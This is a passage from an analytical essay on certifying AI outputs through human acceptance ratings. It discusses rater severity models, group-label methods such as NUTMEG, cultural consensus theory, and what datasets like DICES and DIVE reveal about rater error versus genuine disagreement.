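T5 had the highest raw average of the language models. After the correction, two models that OpenAI had trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Rater 10 had given one of the two harsh, middling scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that developers who rely on raw averages might choose the wrong system.

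That could well happen, but this study is weak evidence that the corrected ranking is the right one. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they took on, so a uniformly harsh rater would lower every system's average by a similar amount, which should barely affect the ranking. The researchers also fitted the model to each system separately, because they could not estimate a version that included the systems as a facet. Separate fits have separate zero points, and the researchers do not explain how they made them comparable. The same rater's estimated severity also varied from system to system, and some of these estimates were based on few ratings. The researchers call the work a proof of concept.

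Centrality creates another problem if a certifier converts scores into verdicts. If a score of 5 or more counts as acceptance, a rater who never goes above 4 will appear to reject everything, even if she means 4 as praise. Raters who choose directly between "accept" and "reject" have only one threshold, so the model cannot separate centrality from severity.

### When a correction is justified

The case for correcting severity is strongest when raters are applying someone else's standard. OpenAI's instructions reserved an accuracy score of 7 for summaries with no incorrect statements or misleading implications. A rater who gives such summaries a 5 for accuracy is misapplying that rule, whatever her values. But for overall quality, the instructions invited raters to consider anything else they felt was important. A low score for overall quality may therefore be a sincere judgement, yet the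 model has a single severity parameter for each rater across all four questions.

A certifier can also correct for an unrepresentative panel without treating any rater as mistaken. Suppose a panel drawn from the population in the example happens to contain seven strict people and three lenient ones. Its expected acceptance rate is 61%. Weighting the two groups equally, as in the population, brings the rate back to 69%. This preserves the disagreement, which setting everyone to average leniency would remove, but it requires a good estimate of how leniency is distributed in the population.

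### AI raters on a human scale

An AI model that stands in for human raters isn't part of the population whose acceptance the certificate describes. If it rates more harshly than the people it replaces, the difference is an error for the certifier's purposes, whatever its cause.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, measured such differences with the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people answered ten questions about social media comments. They kept the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from people's answers, then estimated the severity of nine AI models from the models' answers on 70 comments, each of which more than 200 people had rated. In their usage, a more "severe" rater is less likely to call a comment hateful, and so flags fewer comments.

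All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median person, but to different degrees. GPT-5.4 had a severity of −0.18 and GPT-OSS 120B had −0.76, so GPT-OSS 120B had about 1.8 times GPT-5.4's odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily, with a correlation of 0.52.

Some of this severity was plainly an artefact of question order. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order, the odds that the four least capable of the nine models would choose a more hateful answer fell significantly, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. A considered standard should not depend on whether the question about genocide comes first or last. A certifier could run the same experiment on people, and any severity that changed with the order would be hard to defend as a value.

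The models' severity also depended on the group that a comment targeted. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each pair of model and target group, and 82 of the 126 terms differed significantly from zero. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than predicted. A single severity correction for each model would therefore leave errors in both directions.

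Using AI raters could also understate how much people disagree. On nine of the ten questions, the nine models agreed with one another more than the human raters did. Adjusting each model's severity to match a typical person's would not fix this, because the adjusted ratings would still estimate one typical verdict, while certification requires an estimate of the share of people who accept the output.

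### Severity that depends on the subject

Most models of this kind assume that a rater is equally severe about everything. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) warns that this may be unrealistic, and that these models also ignore the order in which a rater sees the items. Both kinds of variation could help a certifier. A rater who grows harsher through the afternoon is probably tired. A general habit of pressing "reject" can't explain a rater who rejects replies about leaving children alone but accepts recipes as readily as anyone.

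An annotator's severity can depend on which group a comment targets. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, compared 4,276 people's severity towards comments about Black people with their severity towards comments about white people. For the median Black annotator, the odds of choosing a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black. The median white annotator showed almost no difference. Individuals in both groups varied widely. The researchers use the term "sensitivity" because "bias" would imply that annotators depart from a correct answer. Random carelessness would not produce a difference that depends on both the annotator's race and the target's.

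Cucco and colleagues found that disagreement can depend on a comment's subject, even among annotators of similar background. Ten annotators labelled 3,000 Italian comments about immigration, and the number each called racist ranged from 379 to 1,575. The model sorted the annotators into two groups, each with its own scale of racism. The groups mostly agreed but diverged more on comments with political language. Both groups included strict and lenient annotators, so a single ranking by severity would have missed the division. However, the model treats every label as a genuine judgement, so it cannot show whether some annotators were careless.

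Severity that varies with content is therefore better evidence of values than uniform severity, but not proof. The rater who rejects only the replies about children may have misread those questions, or she may dislike long replies and those were longer. The AI models in *Rating the Raters* varied strongly in severity depending on the target group, and Sachdeva and Boudol suspect that safety training makes models quick to flag negative language near a group's name. A link between ratings and personal traits is not conclusive either. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that patterns of response to hate speech differed with age and personality, but acknowledged that these patterns do not directly show how people's beliefs differ.

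Uniform severity also doesn't prove that a rater is in error. Someone who thinks chatbots should not give personal advice may sincerely reject every reply about parenting, health and money. If the study covers only those subjects, her ratings will look the same as those of someone who rates harshly out of habit.

### Anchor items and stated reasons

A certifier can detect some rating habits with anchor items, which are outputs the certifier has strong grounds to think everyone would accept, such as a correct recipe for boiled eggs. Suppose the strict half in the example like the reply about the ten-year-old as much as the lenient half do, but press "reject" out of habit in 43% of the cases where they would otherwise accept it. Their acceptance rate falls from 88% to 50%, just as it would if they had stricter values.

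The two explanations predict different numbers of rejected anchors. Of 20 anchors with an objectionability of −3, a person with that habit will reject about nine, while a person with a leniency of 0 and no such habit will reject about one. Twenty such anchors are therefore enough to tell these two people apart fairly reliably.

Anchors are less useful when a rater thinks "accept" means "excellent". She will accept every excellent anchor and reject merely adequate replies, as a person with high standards would. Adding some correct but dull anchors would show that she rejects dull answers, but not whether she has misunderstood "accept" or really finds them unacceptable. The choice of anchors can also beg the question. If they are chosen only because earlier raters almost all approved them, a rare but sincere objection will count as a mistake.

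At that point the certifier has to ask raters for their reasons. A rater who says "Ten is too young" is applying a standard, while one who says "good answer, but I never give full marks" is describing a scoring habit. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), which is about AI in education, similarly recommends comparing how raters explain their labels.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated AI answers on mental health. The study attributes their disagreements to different clinical frameworks, and takes below-chance agreement on four factors as a sign of systematic disagreement. But three of those four agreement values were within 0.03 of zero, about what unrelated ratings would produce. Only the value for boundaries, −0.20, was far below zero. Even that value isn't enough to tell whether the experts held different principles or read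 the question differently, though their explanations might be.

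## Can a model remove error and still keep several views?

The Dawid-Skene model and MACE count a minority's sincere objections as errors because they allow only one correct label per output. Some other models allow a separate correct label for each group of people and count a verdict as an error only if it differs from the label of the rater's own group.

### One correct label per group

NUTMEG, which Ivey and colleagues published in 2025, extends MACE in this way. The certifier first sorts the raters into groups, for example by age or education. The model then assumes that verdicts arise as follows:

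1. Each group k has one correct label for each output i. Before any verdicts come in, "accept" and "reject" are equally likely, whatever the other groups' labels are.
2. Rater j pays attention to an output with probability θ(j), which Ivey and colleagues call her competence.
3. If she pays attention, she records her group's label.
4. If she doesn't, she answers from a personal habit, such as always accepting or pressing a button at random.

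A program uses the verdicts to estimate each group's labels and each rater's competence. Like one version of MACE, it starts by assuming that most raters are either very careful or very careless.

In the earlier example, ten people judged 1,000 replies without error, and two of them rejected all 200 replies about leaving children unsupervised. If those two are the only parents on the panel and the certifier groups raters by parenthood, NUTMEG gives the parents their own "reject" label for the 200 replies. The 10% acceptance quantile is then 0.8, which is correct. If the certifier instead groups raters by age, and each of the two age groups contains four lenient people and one strict one, both groups' labels are "accept". The two strict raters then look careless, and the quantile is 1.0, the same as with a model that allows only one correct label per output.

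The model can measure error only because it assumes that attentive members of a group never disagree, so any split within a group must involve carelessness. Ivey and colleagues call this assumption a simplification and acknowledge that real groups vary internally.

### Tests on simulated and real raters

Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Each of the 500 items had two possible labels and received five ratings. The share of items on which the groups disagreed ranged from none to all, and the average rate of careless answers from 0 to 25%.

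NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' labels, while MACE, majority voting and two other older methods missed the minority's labels much as the Dawid-Skene model did. NUTMEG did better on the minority's labels without doing worse on the majority's. Its estimates of the raters' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

That comparison probably overstates NUTMEG's advantage for certification. The averages include simulations in which the groups disagreed about most items, where MACE's assumption of a single correct label is badly wrong. A system that deserves a certificate should produce few outputs that divide groups this way. The simulated raters also matched NUTMEG's assumptions, since each group was unanimous and careless raters answered at random, but most of the real spammers that Fleisig and colleagues studied answered much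 like everyone else.

A second simulation varied the size of the minority and the number of labels per item. The groups disagreed on 20% of items, and 10% of answers were careless. The model recovered the minority's labels with the following accuracy:

| Labels per item | Minority is 10% of raters | Minority is 20% | Minority is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 83% |
| 5 | 72% | 85% | 92% |
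| 9 | 82% | 93% | 99% |
| 15 | 89% | 99% | 100% |

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the groups agreed on 80% of items. A program that always gave the minority the majority's label would therefore be right about 80% of the time. With five labels per item, NUTMEG did worse than that when the minority was 10% and only slightly better when it was 20%.

The main difficulty is a lack of data. If 20% of raters belong to the minority and five people judge each item, about a third of items get no minority rater. NUTMEG fills these gaps using other items on which the groups that did answer gave the same labels. A certificate based on these estimates would include verdicts that nobody gave. A certifier can avoid this by recruiting enough people from each group to judge every output and weighting the groups by their share of the population.

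Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real data with POPQUORN, a collection of texts that people had rated for politeness and offensiveness. They trained language models on labels processed in different ways and measured how closely the models predicted the labels that other raters in each demographic group had given. On politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted significantly better than the alternatives with raters grouped by age, education or gender, but not by race. On offensiveness, no method was significantly better than another.

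Ivey and colleagues attribute the second result to disagreements that the groups do not capture. For example, some raters objected to swearing even in a compliment, and the remark "What a gem!" could have been sincere or sarcastic. The positive result for politeness is only indirect evidence that NUTMEG removes errors, because the researchers scored the predictions against raw labels, which also contain errors. They also did not ask the raters whether they stood by the labels the model had discarded.

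### Acceptance rates built from group labels

With one label per group, only a few acceptance rates are possible. If two groups make up 80% and 20% of the population, a reply's acceptance rate must be 0%, 20%, 80% or 100%. A certificate that requires 85% acceptance would then pass the same replies as one that requires 99%. NUTMEG gives a probability for each label, but this measures uncertainty about the group's single label, not the share of its members who accept.

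Suppose 90% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one accept the reply about the ten-year-old. The true acceptance rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. With enough raters, NUTMEG would label the reply "accept" for both groups, which implies an acceptance rate of 100%. A certificate that requires 90% would therefore pass a reply that should fail.

The model can also indicate disagreement where none exists. In the first simulation, its estimates of how often the groups disagreed were too high when disagreement was rare and too low when it was very common. Careless answers made both problems worse. Ivey and colleagues suggest that a single contrary label has more influence at these extremes. The model's starting assumption probably contributes too. If each group's label is equally likely to be "accept" or "reject", two groups should disagree on half of all outputs, so sparse data will leave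 the estimate too close to 50%.

A model can overstate disagreement if it assumes beforehand that acceptance and rejection are equally likely. Suppose the majority accepts all of 1,000 replies and the minority rejects 20 of them. One minority rater judges each reply, and 10% of the time she picks a label at random. She will record about 68 rejections, 19 of them sincere and 49 mistaken. The model would put the probability that the minority rejects each of these 68 replies at 95%, when the correct figure is 28% because the minority rejects so few replies. It would therefore count 68 replies as disputed instead of 20. If the minority is 20% of the population, this error lowers the 5% acceptance quantile from 1.0 to 0.8.

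Acceptance certificates mostly concern systems with little disagreement, where this bias is worst. The bias makes good systems fail certification. Ignoring dissent within groups has the opposite effect, letting bad systems pass, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

The obvious fix is to give each group an acceptance rate for each output instead of a single label. The certifier would then again have to measure the error rates separately, for example with a retest, because a split within a group could be either error or disagreement.

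### Four sources of variation

In the model by Chew and colleagues, introduced earlier, a certifier would count a rater's stable interpretation of an item (δ) as genuine disagreement and momentary noise (σ) as error. The item's ambiguity (β) and the rater's lasting tendencies (ρ) can be either. An ambiguous reply may lead people to misread it or leave them with no settled view, and a lasting tendency to reject replies may come from habit or from strict standards.

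Separating momentary noise from stable differences in verdicts requires a retest. In the earlier example, 86% of 1,000 people accepted the reply, and 9.5% contradicted themselves on the retest. The variance of a single verdict is 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.120, and half the contradiction rate, 0.0475, is the part that varies between occasions. About 39% of the variation is therefore momentary and 61% is stable, but the stable part includes both repeated misreadings and sincere objections.

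Chew and colleagues also propose a way to tell whether a task has one shared truth or several. It requires raters to explain their labels and then judge each other's explanations. The log-odds that judge k endorses rater i's explanation for item j are

α + item(j) + judge(k) + rater(i) + pair(i,k).

The four terms after the average, α, vary at random, and the researchers compare how much each one varies. If the items vary far more than the people do, some items are confusing for everyone, and a single truth is plausible. If the raters and pairs vary far more than the items, people differ in lasting ways, and some pairs regularly find each other's reasoning sensible while others do not, which would suggest several truths.

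They applied this to the judgements of the four VariErr annotators. The variances were as follows:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Pair of rater and judge | 0.23 |
| Rater who wrote the explanation | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the task fits individual truths better than a single shared one, but their results don't justify that much confidence. Under their own test, the variances for raters and pairs should be much larger than the variance for items, but together they are only about a quarter of it. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the judges, who had about a 90% chance of endorsing a typical explanation. A judge one standard deviation stricter than average would endorse it 76% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient would endorse it 97% of the time. As with severity in the Rasch model, this gap can come from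 different standards or from different habits in using the word "valid".

The variance for pairs is better evidence of shared interpretations, but it could also reflect a tendency to favour one's own work, since four of the 16 pairs consist of a person judging their own explanations. Chew and colleagues list other possible sources, such as two people relying on the same shortcut or having learned from the same examples. They say the diagnostic is evidence for human label variation but does not prove it.

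Four people are also too few to estimate how much judges vary. Even if the study had measured each judge's strictness perfectly, a 95% confidence interval for the variance in strictness among all such judges would run from about 0.5 to 20, assuming that strictness is normally distributed. Adding to the study's 7,710 judgements with more from the same four people would barely narrow that interval.

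In another analysis, the researchers counted a label as an error if the annotator later withdrew their explanation for it. An annotator whose tendency to withdraw explanations was one standard deviation below average would withdraw about 2% of them, compared with about 21% for an annotator one standard deviation above average. The second annotator may have made more mistakes or may have been more willing to admit them.

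Annotators also had about one-third lower odds of withdrawing their own explanations on ambiguous items. Chew and colleagues take this as a sign that people find their own ambiguous decisions coherent. However, they called an item ambiguous if annotators had endorsed more than one label for it. Each withdrawal removes an endorsement and makes the item less likely to count as ambiguous, so the definition could produce at least part of the result.

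The study did not measure momentary noise with a true retest either. Its two "trials" scored the same annotation twice, once from the label alone and once from the label and the explanation. The framework usefully lists what a certifier has to separate, but the VariErr data do not show that anyone can yet separate stable interpretation from momentary error. Chew and colleagues recommend having more raters all judge the same items and repeating the measurements over time.

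### Answer keys for several cultures

Anthropologists faced a similar problem decades earlier, because a researcher who asks villagers about plants or diseases may not know the right answers or which villagers are knowledgeable. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) introduced cultural consensus theory to estimate both from the pattern of agreement among the villagers' answers.

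Their model assumes that informant i knows the answer to a question with probability D(i) and otherwise guesses. With L possible answers, the chance of a correct response is

D(i) + (1 − D(i)) / L.

Someone who knows 70% of the answers to a test with five options per question should therefore get 76% right. If two informants agree on a share m of true-or-false questions, 2m − 1 should equal D(1) × D(2). Three informants are then enough to calculate each one's knowledge, using the same arithmetic as Joglekar and colleagues' three-rater formula.

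Romney and colleagues cite a study by the anthropologist James Boster, who asked Aguaruna informants to name manioc plants in gardens. The people who agreed most with others were also the most consistent when retested, which supports the idea that consensus reflects knowledge. That makes sense for plant names, but in an acceptance study, someone with rare but firm standards would be consistent when retested and still agree with hardly anyone else.

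The 1986 model assumes a common truth, meaning one answer key for all informants. Romney and colleagues warn that it does not apply to data that violate this assumption. For example, two informants whose answers are negatively correlated probably do not share the same knowledge.

Later versions allow several answer keys. *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) assigns each person to one of several "cultures", each with its own answer to every question. The model infers who belongs to which culture from the responses, so it needs no demographic information. It also estimates each person's competence and habits in using the scale, and each question's difficulty. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) extends the approach to ordered categories such as ratings from 1 to 5.

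The number of cultures comes partly from the correlations between people. Under the model, the correlation between two people's responses is the product of three other correlations:

(first person with own culture's key) × (second person with own culture's key) × (first key with second key).

If everyone shares a key, the last term is 1, and a single underlying factor explains all the correlations. Additional factors suggest additional cultures.

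In the ten-person example, the eight lenient raters correlate perfectly with one another, and so do the two strict ones. If there were a single answer key, all ten would have to match it perfectly, so a strict and a lenient rater would also correlate perfectly. Their actual correlation is 0.40, so there must be at least two keys. A certifier could find the strict pair this way without knowing that they were parents.

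The method can miss real disagreement when people give scores. Suppose one group scores three replies 90, 70 and 50, and another scores them 70, 50 and 30. The scores rise and fall together, so the correlations suggest a single culture, and the model can treat the 20-point gap as a habit in using the scale. But if acceptance means a score of at least 60, the first group accepts two replies and the second accepts one. If the second group's stricter scores are sincere, the model has removed a disagreement that the certificate should count.

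Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, note that the older models work poorly when each person answers few questions, and that they cannot predict a culture's answer to a new question, even one very similar to an old one. Their version predicts answers from a neural network's representation of each item and does not need the number of cultures to be fixed in advance. They tested it on judgements of subjects such as risk, healthy food, leadership and humour. It could help a certifier find groups in sparse data, but a predicted answer for an unseen reply is not a judgement made by the population.

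Finding groups from behaviour also makes error harder to measure, because the number of groups affects how much dissent the model removes. With one group, the model counts every departure from the group's label as an error. If each rater is a group of one, no verdict can contradict another member's, so the data contain no evidence of error. People who share a misreading, or who accept everything without looking, can also form a group, and the model will then treat their verdicts as a legitimate view.

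### What demographic groups miss

NUTMEG can work with groups inferred from behaviour, but Ivey and colleagues tested it with demographic groups. People of the same age, sex or education often disagree, however. If most genuine disagreement is within demographic groups, a model that keeps only the differences between them will discard most of it as error.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much different kinds of information help predict a person's ratings. They gave a language model a rater's demographics, a sample of past ratings, or a "value profile", a short description of the person's apparent values that another language model writes from those past ratings.

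They measured the usefulness of each kind of information as the improvement in prediction:

information = loss without it − loss with it.

The loss is the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rating the person chose. In bits, a model that gives the chosen rating a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1. If knowing the person's past ratings raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.32, so the past ratings supply 0.68 bits. The researchers trained a separate model for each kind of information and tested it on raters who were not in its training data.

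They focused on the four largest of their six datasets. Past ratings improved predictions on all four, and the best value profiles kept more than 70% of the information in those ratings. Three of the four had demographic data, which helped substantially only on OpinionQA, a survey of Americans' opinions where political affiliation was highly predictive. It added little on hate speech and on DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations. The objection is therefore sound for most of these tasks. A certifier who relied on demographic groups would miss differences that raters' past ratings reveal.

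Sorting raters into a few groups based on behaviour worked much better in the study, which partly answers the objection. The researchers took 100 value profiles, chose the two, four or eight that best predicted everyone's ratings, and clustered raters by assigning each to the closest profile. Two clusters kept 60% of the information in past ratings on DICES and 51% on OpinionQA. Eight clusters did about as well as individual profiles. On DICES, two clusters predicted ratings better than the raters' country did. On the other two large datasets, clusters kept at least 20% of the information, but far less than individual profiles.

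One of those two datasets, ValuePrism, contains no individual raters. The researchers treated each value, right or duty in it as a separate annotator, so its results are weak evidence of how people disagree. Also, keeping 60% of the information in past ratings does not mean explaining 60% of disagreement, because past ratings predict only part of what people do.

The OpinionQA clusters largely reproduced the division between liberals and conservatives, while the four DICES clusters cut across every demographic group. With two clusters, one profile described a high tolerance for offensive language and the other a strong reaction to negativity. This looks like a difference in severity, so the certifier would still need anchor items or stated reasons to tell whether it reflects values or scoring habits. The certifier could also show raters their written profiles and ask whether they agree with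 them. Sorensen and colleagues warn that different values may fit the same ratings and that the language model may infer the wrong ones.

### Unpredicted verdicts

Even the best clusters fail to predict many verdicts. Counting those verdicts as errors can make error look several times larger than it is, as it did on the web pages that Gordon and colleagues examined. Sorensen and colleagues note that people with shared values may still give different ratings. They also say that when clusters predict poorly, it is hard to know whether the method missed the right groups or people's differences don't fall into groups. For example, someone may reject the reply about the ten-year-old because of something that happened to a neighbour's child, which no cluster or profile would reveal.

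Sorensen and colleagues found that their models were well calibrated, meaning that ratings the models gave an 80% probability occurred about 80% of the time. Calibration helps estimate how a group will vote, but it does not show why its members differ. The models also cannot replace real raters yet. When the researchers used simulated raters to predict how much people would agree on each item, the predictions explained less than 20% of the variation, partly because only about five people had rated each item, which made the observed agreement imprecise.

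Suppose 100 people have the same value profile, and 80 accept a reply while 20 reject it. The best prediction for each person is an 80% chance of acceptance, which gives an average loss of 0.72 bits. The loss is the same whether 20 people firmly object or all 100 like the reply and each has a 20% chance of rejecting it by mistake. The true acceptance rate is 80% in the first case and 100% in the second. If the certifier asks the 20 people who rejected the reply to judge it again, all 20 should reject it in the first case, but only about four should in the second.

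## What do datasets with individual raters' labels show?

To try these methods on real verdicts, a certifier needs data in which many people judge the same output and each verdict has a rater ID. Such data are scarce because most annotation projects use only three to five raters per item. One exception is DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe in *DICES Dataset*.

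In both DICES datasets, people tried to provoke a chatbot into undesirable answers, and raters judged the safety of its last reply in each conversation. DICES-990 contains 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each. Its 173 raters, who lived in India and the United States, each saw only some of the conversations. DICES-350 contains 350 conversations, and all 123 of its raters, who lived in the United States, judged every one. Because they all saw the same replies, a rater who looks stricter than the rest can't look that way because she saw worse replies.

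The DICES-350 raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy breaches, and a single "yes" made the overall verdict "unsafe". Like a unanimity rule, this magnifies occasional mistakes. If a rater mistakenly answers "yes" to 1% of the questions, with each mistake independent of the others, she will call about 15% of the safe replies unsafe.

Safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and the majority of raters disagreed with them on 34%. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" in 30% of conversations, while the reverse happened in 4%. If the experts' labels are taken as correct, the majority missed many unsafe replies. An acceptance certificate would count those replies as accepted by most raters, unless the raters had overlooked something they would themselves object to.

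### The raters who were left out

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters from DICES-350 for low-quality work, and 13 of the 173 from DICES-990. They looked for people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. They counted how often each rater took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time of 120 seconds, then decided by hand whom to remove. MACE and similar programs later performed poorly at identifying the 19 DICES-350 "spammers" from labels alone.

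Such filtering can change a certified figure substantially. Suppose, hypothetically, that the 104 retained raters accept 80% of replies. Putting the other 19 back raises the figure to (0.80 × 104 + 19) / 123 = 83% if they accept every reply, and lowers it to (0.80 × 104) / 123 = 68% if they reject every reply. An acceptance quantile of 0.80 would shift by the same amounts, because the 19 would change every reply's rate in the same way.

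The second shift is four times the first because people who reject everything are 80 points from an 80% average, while people who accept everything are only 20 points from it. When most people like a system, the certifier should therefore worry most about discarding sincere objectors.

Removing raters for speed is safer to reuse than removing them for giving every conversation the same label. Speed is evidence of carelessness whatever the verdict. A uniform label is suspicious in DICES-350 because the researchers deliberately drew about half of the conversations from those with an earlier "unsafe" label. But a system good enough to certify may produce hardly any bad replies. Someone who accepts each reply with a probability of 99.9% has a 70% chance of accepting 350 in a row, and the rule would then remove her even though she was satisfied with the replies. Mixing in some terrible replies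 would make the rule safer.

Filtering can also change the make-up of the panel. The 19 raters removed included 14 of the 61 men but 5 of the 62 women, and 6 of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latino raters. If these groups accept outputs at different rates, the average acceptance rate changes even when every removal is justified. The certifier can correct for this by weighting the remaining raters to match the population.

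For the DIVE dataset, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, had people rate the harmfulness of 1,000 pairs of prompts and AI-generated images on a five-point scale. Each rater judged about 50 pairs plus five harmless ones, such as a photo of an Irish dog, as attention checks. These checks catch raters who call everything harmful but not those who call everything harmless, so the researchers also flagged anyone who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times. They then reviewed the flagged raters by hand.

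That threshold may suit DIVE, whose images came from a contest to produce unsafe ones, but it would badly distort an acceptance study. If a typical rater accepts 90% of 55 outputs, she accepts about 50, and the rule would flag almost everyone except the objectors. A certifier should set the rules for removing raters before looking at any verdicts, and publish the acceptance figure with and without the excluded raters.

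### What "unsure" means

After the removals, DICES-350 has 36,400 overall verdicts. Just over 60% are "safe", 33% are "unsafe" and 6% are "unsure". Taking the first figure as 61%, the acceptance rate depends on how the certifier codes the last group:

| Treatment of "unsure" | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| Counts as not accepting | 61% |
| Left out | 65% |
| Counts as accepting | 67% |

The cautious choice is to report 61%, as with people who have no settled view. But an "unsure" verdict doesn't always mean the rater was undecided overall. In DICES, a rater who answered "no" to 15 questions and "unsure" to one was recorded as "unsure" overall, even if her only doubt was whether some claim in the reply was outdated.

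DIVE handled this better by asking people why they were unsure. They could say that they couldn't make sense of the image, that they lacked the cultural background, or that they had another reason, which they had to explain. Someone who can't make sense of an image may be pointing to a defect in the output, while someone who lacks the background might be able to decide after a short explanation.

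### Differences between groups

The main group findings in the DICES paper concern how much members of a group agree with one another. By a chance-corrected measure, Latino raters agreed significantly more than other groups. By two other measures, including the share of a group that gives its most common verdict, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. These findings don't show which group accepts more replies. Members of a group may agree more because they share values or because they make fewer mistakes. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items.

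Rastogi and colleagues compared how harmful raters from different groups personally found images. A Black rater had a 57% probability of giving a higher score than a white rater, where 50% would mean no difference. The probability was 55% for women compared with men and 50.3% for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The age difference was statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

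When raters were asked how harmful other people would find the image, the gaps shrank, to 53% for race and 52% for sex. Every group also gave higher scores on that question. So a certifier who asks whether a reply is acceptable "to people" will get different numbers from one who asks "Do you accept it?", and only the second question matches the definition of acceptance.

Most disagreement remained even within narrow groups. Among the age and ethnic groups, young Black raters agreed with one another most, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.33, compared with 0.24 for all raters. Similarly, Sorensen and colleagues found that demographics do little to help predict DICES ratings.

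Small average differences can still matter for particular outputs. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and looked for images that a panel from one group would probably flag and a panel of everyone else would probably pass. Among 450 images chosen for possible bias, they found 24 to 28 such cases for each of three groups, South Asian, Latino and Black raters. That is about 6% of the images, enough to affect a low acceptance quantile while barely moving an average. The proportion would probably be lower for ordinary images, because the researchers favoured images on which earlier raters had disagreed.

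### Inferring a rater's rules

A retest cannot detect a misreading that a rater repeats. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to find such errors by working out each rater's rules from her labels. They call the result an Annotator Policy Model, and in its rule-based version they build it as follows:

1. A language model lists concepts that bear on safety, such as a weapon. For DICES the list also includes behaviour, such as the chatbot asking a follow-up question.
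2. A second model marks which concepts appear in each conversation.
3. A program looks for a few combinations of concepts that predict one rater's labels. If any combination is present, the prediction is "unsafe", and otherwise it is "safe".
4. The researchers compare two sets of rules and pick out those that appear in only one.

They validated the method on language models acting as annotators because they could give the models known rules. They told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the method recovered the difference. They also had GPT-4o edit unsafe texts to remove the concepts behind a verdict. In most cases the annotator's new verdict matched the prediction, though some edits only added a note that the text was fictional.

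The predictions were 71% to 83% accurate across the five language models, although the paper's abstract gives a figure above 80%. On one of the two datasets, the rules identified only 48% to 62% of the items that a model had labeled unsafe. People are probably less consistent than these models, so their rules should be harder to recover.

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to DICES-350, comparing each rater's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters called a conversation unsafe whenever the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had answered safely. The researchers classify this as a misunderstanding, because the task was to judge the chatbot's reply.

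That explanation may be right, but the labels have at least two others. First, some raters may have judged the whole exchange because of how the questions were worded. The DICES paper describes the questions as asking whether "the conversation" contains harmful content, although the screen highlighted the last reply. Second, some raters may sincerely object when a chatbot is friendly to someone hateful. A certifier could separate these cases by showing raters a conversation in which the chatbot firmly refuses a hateful user. Raters who judge the whole exchange will still reject it, while those who object to friendliness should accept it.

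Oesterling and colleagues describe two other kinds of objection that they say the policy does not clearly settle. Some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Others objected when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, which could encourage the user to go on. The experts labeled the researchers' examples of both as safe, but the researchers think the first objection has merit. A certifier who treated the experts' labels as correct would count both objections as mistakes.

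The researchers looked for differing values by fitting rules to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied warmly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to find it acceptable. In another conversation, the chatbot gave a reply about tea for a cough that could be taken as medical advice. Raters with a college education objected to it, and raters with less education did not.

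These comparisons are suggestive at best. A majority label hides dissent within the group, and a few people can reverse it in groups this small. The analysis covers all 43,050 labels from 123 raters, so it appears to include the 19 raters whom the creators of DICES had removed. Those 19 included eight of the full pool's 36 Millennials.

Oesterling and colleagues say that their models show what people disagree about but not why. A certifier can best use the rules to decide which raters to question. If ten raters seem to be judging the user's words, she can show them the task again with clearer instructions and see how many change their verdicts.

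### Split preferences between chatbot answers

The datasets in *Diverging Preferences* are closer to ordinary chatbot use. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless they gave only ties and slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

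Error alone could produce splits about this often. If four people all prefer the same answer and each has an independent 10% chance of recording the wrong one, their labels will differ on 34% of pairs. With three people, the figure is 27%. The comparison is rough because the real raters could also record ties, but frequent disagreement alone is not evidence that raters' tastes differ.

The case for differing tastes therefore depends on the taxonomy of causes, which has ten categories in four classes:

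| Class | Categories | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
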